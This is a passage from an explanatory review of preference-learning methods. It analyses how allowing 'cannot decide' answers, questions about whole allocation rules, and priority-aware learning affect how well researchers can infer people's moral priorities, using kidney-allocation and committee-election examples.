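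| Extra years of life | Cut-off for w | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Not indifferent | 0.5 to 1 |
| 6.7 | 0.75 | Indifferent | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.625 | Indifferent | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 8.9 | 0.563 | Not indifferent | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 8.4 | 0.594 | Not indifferent | 0.594 to 0.625 |
| 8.2 | 0.609 | Indifferent | 0.594 to 0.609 |

These are the same intervals as in the earlier search with forced choices, where the chance of getting all six answers right was about 5%. Here it is 100%, though a real person is unlikely to be reliably indifferent to a difference of 8.2 years but never to one of 8.4.

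The advantage also grows as the learner narrows down the weight. Suppose the learner knows that the weight is either 0.58 or 0.62. A forced choice between two patients who tie at 0.6, such as one with 13.3 extra years and one with five extra dependents, yields only 0.02 bits. Asking whether the person is indifferent between two patients who differ by 8.3 years shows which weight is correct, because the person is indifferent at 0.58 but not at 0.62. One indifference question therefore provides about as much information as 50 forced ones. If the weight were either 0.59 or 0.61, it would provide about as much as 200.

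Three other results fit this explanation. First, separating indifference from conflict made almost no difference, and the learner with a single "cannot decide" answer did nearly as well as the one with two. The explanation depends mainly on the sharp boundary of indifference, and merging the two answers barely blurs that boundary when one patient is at least as good as the other on every feature. With both thresholds at 0.4, a person whose valence is just below the threshold always says "cannot decide". If it is just above, they pick the better patient 92% of the time and say "cannot decide" only 8% of the time.

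The learner that had to estimate the thresholds was also nearly as fast as the one that knew them. An unknown indifference threshold adds only one more number to find, and the learner can find it with the same error-free search. In the kidney example, the learner can find where indifference ends for each feature. For this person, it ends at 8.3 extra years (0.417 on the scale for years) and at 3.1 extra dependents (0.625 on the scale for dependents). The weight on years must therefore be 0.625/0.417 = 1.5 times the weight on dependents, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The threshold is then 0.6 × 0.417 = 0.25.

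In another test, Flanigan and Si did not give the learners the logistic form of the noise, so the learners had to fit a flexible noise curve made from three normal distributions. This slowed learning from forced choices but had essentially no effect on the learner with two undecided answers. A learner that gets much of its information from error-free answers depends less on an accurate noise model.

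If reports of indifference were noisy too, the error-free search would no longer be possible, and most of the large saving in questions would be lost. Suppose the chance of reporting indifference followed a logistic curve around the threshold of 0.25, with the same β of 10. For the person with a weight of 0.6, knowing whether they are indifferent would then be worth at most about a fifth as much as an answer to the best forced question.

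Conflict, which the model already treats as noisy, could still help. The table shows how many answers to the best question are needed for a standard error of 0.01 in the kidney example, if nobody is indifferent and the conflict threshold is 0.4.

| True weight on years | Forced choice | "Cannot decide" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 160 |
| 0.7 | 190 | 100 |

Allowing "cannot decide" nearly halves the number of answers needed when the weight is 0.7 but more than doubles it when the weight is 0.5. At 0.5, the most informative forced-choice question trades the largest possible difference in years against the largest possible difference in dependents. People who are allowed to answer "cannot decide" do so 96% of the time on this question, so small changes in the weight hardly affect their answers. At 0.7, the same question falls exactly on the boundary between "cannot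 decide" and a clear choice, where each answer is most informative.

The simulated people had most of their weight on one or two priorities, which tends to favour the undecided format. Even so, that format never saves much more than half the questions in this example, compared with a forty-fold saving in the simulation. The numbers would differ with five priorities, but the example gives no reason to expect a large saving from conflict alone.

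Flanigan and Si's appendix includes a more direct test, in runs where the indifference threshold is zero and the only undecided answers are noisy reports of conflict. If the advantage over forced choice is much smaller in those runs, error-free indifference explains most of the advantage. The figures they quote in the text can't be used to check this, because they come from runs in which both thresholds were 0.4 or 0.6. Rerunning the simulation with noise at the boundary of indifference would be an even better test, since real people are undecided because of both indifference and conflict.

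Real people probably make errors when they report indifference. When researchers repeated the same forced-choice kidney questions, people often changed their answers to the difficult ones. They would probably also waver on whether two patients differ enough to matter. The saving in questions found in the simulation is therefore best read as an upper limit.

### Overuse of the undecided answer

The simulated people never say "cannot decide" to save effort. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might, so their assumption could favour the richer format. The coin-flip survey suggested that people did not flip mainly to save effort, but some may still have used the coin to skip hard questions.

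The harm from undecided answers depends on whether the learner accounts for them. Suppose a person answers "indifferent" to a random 20% of the questions they could have answered, and otherwise follows the model. If the learner accounts for this habit, a question that splits the remaining weights evenly yields 0.61 bits instead of 1. The search then needs about two thirds more questions, but it still converges quickly on the true weight.

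A learner that does not account for the habit can permanently rule out the true weight. Suppose a person with a weight of 0.6 carelessly reports indifference between two patients who differ by ten years. The learner in the search above concludes that the weight is below 0.5, because the model treats that answer as impossible at any higher weight, and no later answers can correct the error. The same thing happens when someone picks the patient with slightly more years to gain but the model predicts indifference.

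Estimating the thresholds gives some protection against noisy answers, because the learner can account for a surprising answer by adjusting the threshold instead of the weight. Something like this may explain why, in the simulation with an indifference threshold of 0.8, the learner that had to estimate the thresholds was briefly ahead of the one that was given them. Flanigan and Si suggest that uncertainty about the thresholds kept it from reacting too strongly to noisy early answers.

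A more reliable precaution is to use a model that allows for occasional careless answers, so that no single answer can rule out a weight completely. The researcher could estimate how common careless answers are by including a few pairs in which one patient is much better on every feature. Someone who often says "cannot decide" about those pairs is probably answering carelessly.

This check would miss people who answer easy questions carefully and use "cannot decide" to avoid the hard ones, because their answers look like those of someone with a high conflict threshold. That may not matter much for learning the weights, since they still skip the questions where the evidence is balanced, but it would matter if the researcher wanted to report how often people feel torn.

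### Randomly chosen questions

Flanigan and Si used active learning for every format because a fixed list of questions might suit one format better than another. They warn that undecided answers may help less when questions are chosen at random, because indecision may then come up less often or on less informative questions.

The kidney example suggests that the difference could be large. Suppose the learner has narrowed the weight on years to between 0.58 and 0.62, and the person is indifferent exactly when a pair's valence is below a threshold of 0.25. Only about 1 random pair in 45 has a valence below the threshold at one end of this range and above it at the other. For all other pairs, the learner gains no new information about the weight from whether the person is indifferent. Each time the range halves, the informative pairs become about half as common, so each halving takes about twice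 as many random questions as the last.

Even the active learners in the simulation could choose from only 50 random pairs at a time, which may be one reason progress slowed. The weight error fell below 0.05 within about 25 questions, but reaching 0.014 took most of the remaining 75.

Many preference surveys show everyone the same pairs or draw them at random, so adding "cannot decide" to an existing questionnaire would probably save fewer questions than the simulation suggests. A learner that searches for the boundary of indifference is also especially vulnerable to shifting preferences, because it relies on the threshold staying the same between questions. If people become more willing to say "cannot decide" as they get tired, the learner may wrongly infer that their values have changed.

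## Questions that can reveal priorities about the whole pattern

The savings in the previous section apply to separable priorities. Forced answers about single cases can fail to reveal a concern such as egalitarianism, and allowing "cannot decide" reveals it only if people answer in a particular way. Questions about whole rules reveal such concerns more dependably but are harder to answer.

### When "cannot decide" leaves a trace

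Flanigan and Si's erasure theorem covers only people who are never undecided, so what follows is a calculation from their model, not a published result.

This example again has the two recipients and two equal goods, but the person now gives egalitarianism a weight of 0.6 and family 0.4, and recipient a is their relative. The researcher asks who should get the first good without saying who gets the second. As before, half of the egalitarian gaps are +1 and half are −1, and the family gap is always 0.5 in favour of a.

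| How the person pools the gaps | Evidence for a | Evidence for b | Valence | Decisiveness | Answer with both thresholds at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Indifferent |
| Strongest case | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | Conflicted |

If the person averages, egalitarianism adds nothing to either side. It only lowers family's weight from 1 to 0.4, which weakens the total evidence. A researcher who knew the indifference threshold could notice this, but the threshold is usually unknown, so allowing "cannot decide" does not help. Someone who cares only about family, with β = 4 and a threshold of 0.625, would give exactly the same answers as this egalitarian with β = 10 and a threshold of 0.25.

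If the person goes by the strongest case, egalitarianism adds 0.6 to both sides. With β = 10, they report conflict 81% of the time and pick a only 18% of the time. Someone who cared only about family would pick a at least half the time unless they were indifferent, so a researcher who was sure that nothing else favoured b could infer that something was missing.

Researchers can seldom be that sure. A weight of 0.57 on family and 0.43 on some ordinary priority that favours b, such as greater need, would produce the same answers with β = 28. They could easily mistake a concern for equality for a concern about need.

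A more revealing question is a choice between two identical recipients, both strangers to the person answering. Someone with only separable priorities is indifferent, because those priorities favour neither recipient. The egalitarian who goes by the strongest case has evidence of 0.6 on each side and feels conflicted. The researcher can see this difference only if people can report indifference and conflict separately. That distinction hardly mattered for learning speed in the simulations. Even with separate answers, a person may feel torn between two identical patients simply because one of them will die.

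The trace also weakens as the number of cases grows. With ten goods, each one matters less to the whole rule, and the valence falls from 1.4 to 0.28. With twelve goods it is 0.23, and the person says they are indifferent. Flanigan and Si avoid this problem in their simulations of separable priorities by not dividing a case's effect by the number of cases. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people see one kidney among thousands as a small part of a policy or as a serious decision in itself.

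### Asking about whole rules

If the researcher instead asks, "Should both goods go to a, or should each person get one?", the person answering no longer has to guess what happens elsewhere. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for whole rules the same way as for single cases. Giving each person one good is ahead by 1 on egalitarianism, which gives 0.6. Giving both to a is ahead by 0.5 on family, which gives 0.2. The decisiveness is half of the valence, so the person answering clearly chooses one each.

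The evidence for the even split is now the egalitarian weight itself. One answer still gives only a bound: without noise or indecision, choosing one each implies a weight above 0.33. The researcher can narrow this down by making equality more costly to the relative. With ten equal goods, the questions could be:

| Alternative to giving a all ten goods | Egalitarian weight needed to prefer it | Answer of a person with a weight of 0.6 |
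|---|---|---|
| Five to a and five to b | More than 0.33 | The alternative |
| Three to a and seven to b | More than 0.54 | The alternative |
| Two to a and eight to b | More than 0.67 | All ten to a |

These answers put the weight between 0.54 and 0.67. Forced choices between such divisions cannot distinguish between weights below 0.33, but this doesn't matter here because everyone with a weight that low wants a to have everything.

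A researcher can get the same information by adding the background to a question about a single case. "The second good will go to a. Who should get the first?" is a choice between giving both goods to a and giving one to each person. The evidence is again 0.2 against 0.6, so the respondent picks b. If the second good will go to b, all the evidence favours a. The respondent who could not decide when the question left out the second good can now decide in both cases.

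Their earlier indecision therefore came from missing information, not from an unresolvable conflict between their values. Flanigan and Si prove that this cannot happen if every priority is separable. A person is then undecided about a case exactly when they are undecided between two whole rules that differ only in that case. A simple follow-up for anyone who answers "cannot decide" would be to repeat the question with two different backgrounds. If the answer reverses, the person cares about something that single cases cannot show.

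In real applications a rule covers thousands of cases, too many for anyone to look through, so the researcher has to summarise them. For example, under one policy recipients might gain an average of 14 years, and 20% of kidneys might go to patients without dependents. Under another, the average gain might be 12 years, and 45% of kidneys might go to those patients.

Researchers have begun to ask questions of this kind. Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, built an online interface to learn which policies people prefer for prioritising COVID-19 patients, based on real data from the United Kingdom. They used it to compare actively chosen questions with random ones. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making Through Comparative Feedback* studies a theoretical setting in which a user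 with unknown weights on several objectives says which of two policies they prefer.

The researcher decides which facts go into a summary, and a concern that the summary leaves out cannot affect the answer. People may also find it hard to imagine what a change from 20% to 45% means for actual patients. Averages hide the personal details that participants in the kidney interviews reasoned about. A sensible compromise might be to learn the weights on patients' features from single cases, and to learn priorities about patterns such as group shares from questions about whole rules.

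### Priority-aware learning

Flanigan and Si propose a method that would use both kinds of information. They call it *priority-aware learning* because the learner starts from the priorities the person has described.

1. Ask the person to describe in words how the rule should and should not behave.
2. Turn each statement into a formula that gives every possible rule a value.
3. Ask comparison questions. For each one, use the formulas to calculate how strongly each priority favours either option.
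4. Treat the answer as a constraint on the weights, and discard the weights that violate it.
5. Ask the person why they gave that answer. If the explanation contains a new priority, add it to the list and reinterpret all the earlier answers.
6. Choose the next question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

Once the formulas and the pooling method are fixed, valence and decisiveness are both weighted sums, so each answer gives linear constraints, as in the halving searches described earlier.

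To see how this works, suppose a person wants a to receive 60% of the goods and b 40%, but b is now their relative. Call the weight on proportionality w, so that the weight on family is 1 − w. There are again two equal goods. If the person averages over background rules, proportionality favours a by 0.2 in each question and family favours b by 0.5:

valence = 0.2w + 0.5(1 − w)

decisiveness for a = 0.2w − 0.5(1 − w)

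With both thresholds at 0.25 and no noise, each of the four possible answers leaves a different range for w:

| Answer | Constraint | Range for w |
|---|---|---|
| a | Valence ≥ τ_r and decisiveness ≥ τ_κ × valence | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| b | Valence ≥ τ_r and −decisiveness ≥ τ_κ × valence | 0 to 0.60 |
| Conflicted | Valence ≥ τ_r and the size of the decisiveness < τ_κ × valence | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Indifferent | Valence < τ_r | Above 0.83 |

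A person with w = 0.55 picks b for both goods. A learner that assumes separability would recommend giving b everything, with a regret of 0.16. A priority-aware learner infers only that w is at most 0.60. Giving b everything is the best rule only if w is below 0.42, so this bound leaves the best rule uncertain.

It could then ask, "Should both goods go to b, or should each person get one?" The person chooses one each, so w must be at least 0.54. After these two answers, w must lie between 0.54 and 0.60, and giving each person one good is the best rule throughout that range.

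If answers were noisy, the learner would make some weights less probable instead of discarding them. An unknown indifference threshold fits into the linear constraints, but an unknown conflict threshold multiplies the weights, which makes the constraints nonlinear. Flanigan and Si therefore suggest trying a range of values for the conflict threshold.

Flanigan and Si claim that the constraints eventually narrow the weights to their true values if the weights are identifiable. This seems too strong when the answers are noise-free and there are only finitely many cases. Such answers leave a range of possible weights, as the example shows. Finding the exact values would require either noisy answers whose frequencies the learner can measure or an unlimited variety of questions.

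The learner must also know how the person pools the background rules. If the person in the example goes by the strongest case, an answer of b implies that w is at most 0.37, not 0.60. Flanigan and Si's short formulas for the constraints assume that reversing the options changes only the sign of each priority's pooled gap. That is true for averages but not for the strongest case, where one priority can support both options.

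Calculating the pooled gaps exactly may be impossible for a large set of rules. Flanigan and Si suggest approximating the gaps with a random sample of background rules.

Translating words into formulas is harder. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule's value is the share of cases in which it saves the larger group, or that its value is 1 if it always saves the larger group and 0 otherwise. A rule that saves the larger group in 999 of 1,000 equally common cases has a value of 0.999 under the first reading and 0 under the second. Flanigan and Si give both formulas and acknowledge that the person may not know which one they mean. They suggest that the learner keep several possible formulas and ask more questions when the difference would affect the result.

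The person may also not mention a priority. Flanigan and Si think it reasonable to assume that the most important ones come up first, but the psychology research they review gives some reason to doubt this. People often consider only a few values unless they expect to have to justify themselves, and according to some theories, they judge by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. A missing priority is especially dangerous if it is perfectly inseparable, because forced answers about single cases would never reveal it.

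Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning but have not tested it in simulations or with people. The most useful first test might be to ask people for their priorities, fit the weights to half of their answers, and check whether those weights predict people's choices between whole rules better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model does.

### Asking for objectives and reasons

A researcher could ask people for the weights directly instead of inferring them from comparisons. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) studies this approach for dividing goods among people. Normally, each person reports how much they value each item, and the designer maximises the total value. Shirali and colleagues point out that these reports cannot express a dislike of inequality, so in their framework, people also report how much they care about each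 of several objectives.

Their main example uses a standard model of inequality aversion:

satisfaction = value of own items − α × average shortfall behind others − β × average lead over others

(This β measures discomfort at having more than others, not noise.) Both averages are over all the other people. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2 for each of two people, and only two divisions are possible:

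| Division | Total value of items | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for one and 4 for the other | 14 | 8.8 + 2.2 = 11 |
| 6.5 for one and 6 for the other | 12.5 | 6.4 + 5.85 = 12.25 |

The usual method picks the unequal division, and the participatory one picks the nearly equal division. Switching to the participatory method loses 1.5 on the designer's original measure but gains 1.25 on the participants' own measure. Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality and does not depend on the number of people. But a single person's loss can grow with the number of participants.

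Egalitarianism cannot disappear in this approach, because people express it as a view about the whole division. But they have to supply numbers such as 0.3. Few people know their own α, and some might exaggerate it to get a better share. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to encourage honest reports, but their results are theoretical. Comparing whole rules requires less precision, because people only have to say which outcome they prefer.

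Researchers can also learn priorities from the reasons people give. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which each participant distributes a fixed number of points among policy options and explains their choices. The method represents each explanation as the set of values it mentions, and uses the points and explanations together to estimate how the participant ranks the values. It assumes that if a value influenced a choice, the participant will mention it when explaining that choice.

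Because participants judge whole policies, they do not need to guess a background rule. Flanigan and Si note two other differences from their own model. This method treats each value as a label, such as "cost-effectiveness", rather than a formula that could evaluate a new policy. It also combines values linearly, which settles every trade-off and hides any conflict. Participants' explanations might still help detect conflict. Someone who splits their points evenly between two policies is probably torn if they give strong but different reasons for each, and may be indifferent if they give hardly any reasons. Priority-aware learning would use explanations similarly, but would turn each one into a formula before estimating its weight.

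### What committee elections show

Voting theorists have more practical experience with this problem, because voters often care about the make-up of a committee as well as its individual members. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) discusses elections in which the alternatives are combinations like these.

In 2006, the mathematician Thomas Ratliff described an election at Wheaton College in which every voter wanted a committee with both women and men, but only men won. In *Complexities of electing diverse committees*, Ratliff and Saari (2013) attribute the result to a ballot that split preferences about the whole committee into votes on individual candidates.

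The voters also ranked all eight possible committees, which had three seats with two candidates for each. More than half of the voters had favourite and least favourite committees that shared at least one member. This is strong evidence of inseparable preferences, because a voter who judges every seat separately would fill the best committee with their preferred candidates and the worst with the other three, leaving no overlap.

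The same test works for decision rules. The person with weights of 0.6 on egalitarianism and 0.4 on family likes it best when a and b get one good each, and least when b gets both. Either way of splitting the goods shares one decision with the worst rule. A researcher could therefore ask for someone's favourite and least favourite rules from a short list and look for overlap, without needing a formula for what the person cares about. The list would have to include the exact opposite of the favourite rule, because otherwise an overlap could come from the choice of rules on the list.

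Ranking every combination soon becomes impractical. Choosing four committee members from eight candidates already gives 70 combinations. Endriss (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, lists several alternatives. Voters can choose from a few preselected combinations, name only their favourite, vote on one issue at a time, or describe their preferences in a compact form. Each has a counterpart in preference learning. Preselected combinations correspond to questions about a few whole rules, voting on one issue at a time corresponds to stating the background in each question, and a compact description corresponds to the formulas in priority-aware learning.

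Ratliff and Saari show that a simple ballot can achieve a lot when the organisers already know what voters care about. Suppose a committee has three seats, with one tenured and one untenured candidate for each seat, and every voter wants a mix of the two. Each voter names only their favourite mixed committee. The candidate on that ballot whose tenure status differs from the other two gets two points, and the others get one each.

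In Ratliff and Saari's example, twelve voters all name mixed committees, but a majority vote for each seat elects three untenured members. With the extra point, the tenured candidate for the third seat wins by 10 points to 8, and the committee is mixed. They prove that this weighting always satisfies the shared requirement, apart from ties. Under the majority vote, about 4 to 9% of elections would produce a uniform committee if voters' preferences were random. The method depends on knowing the requirement in advance and on everyone sharing it, and a researcher trying to find out what one person cares about can rely on neither.
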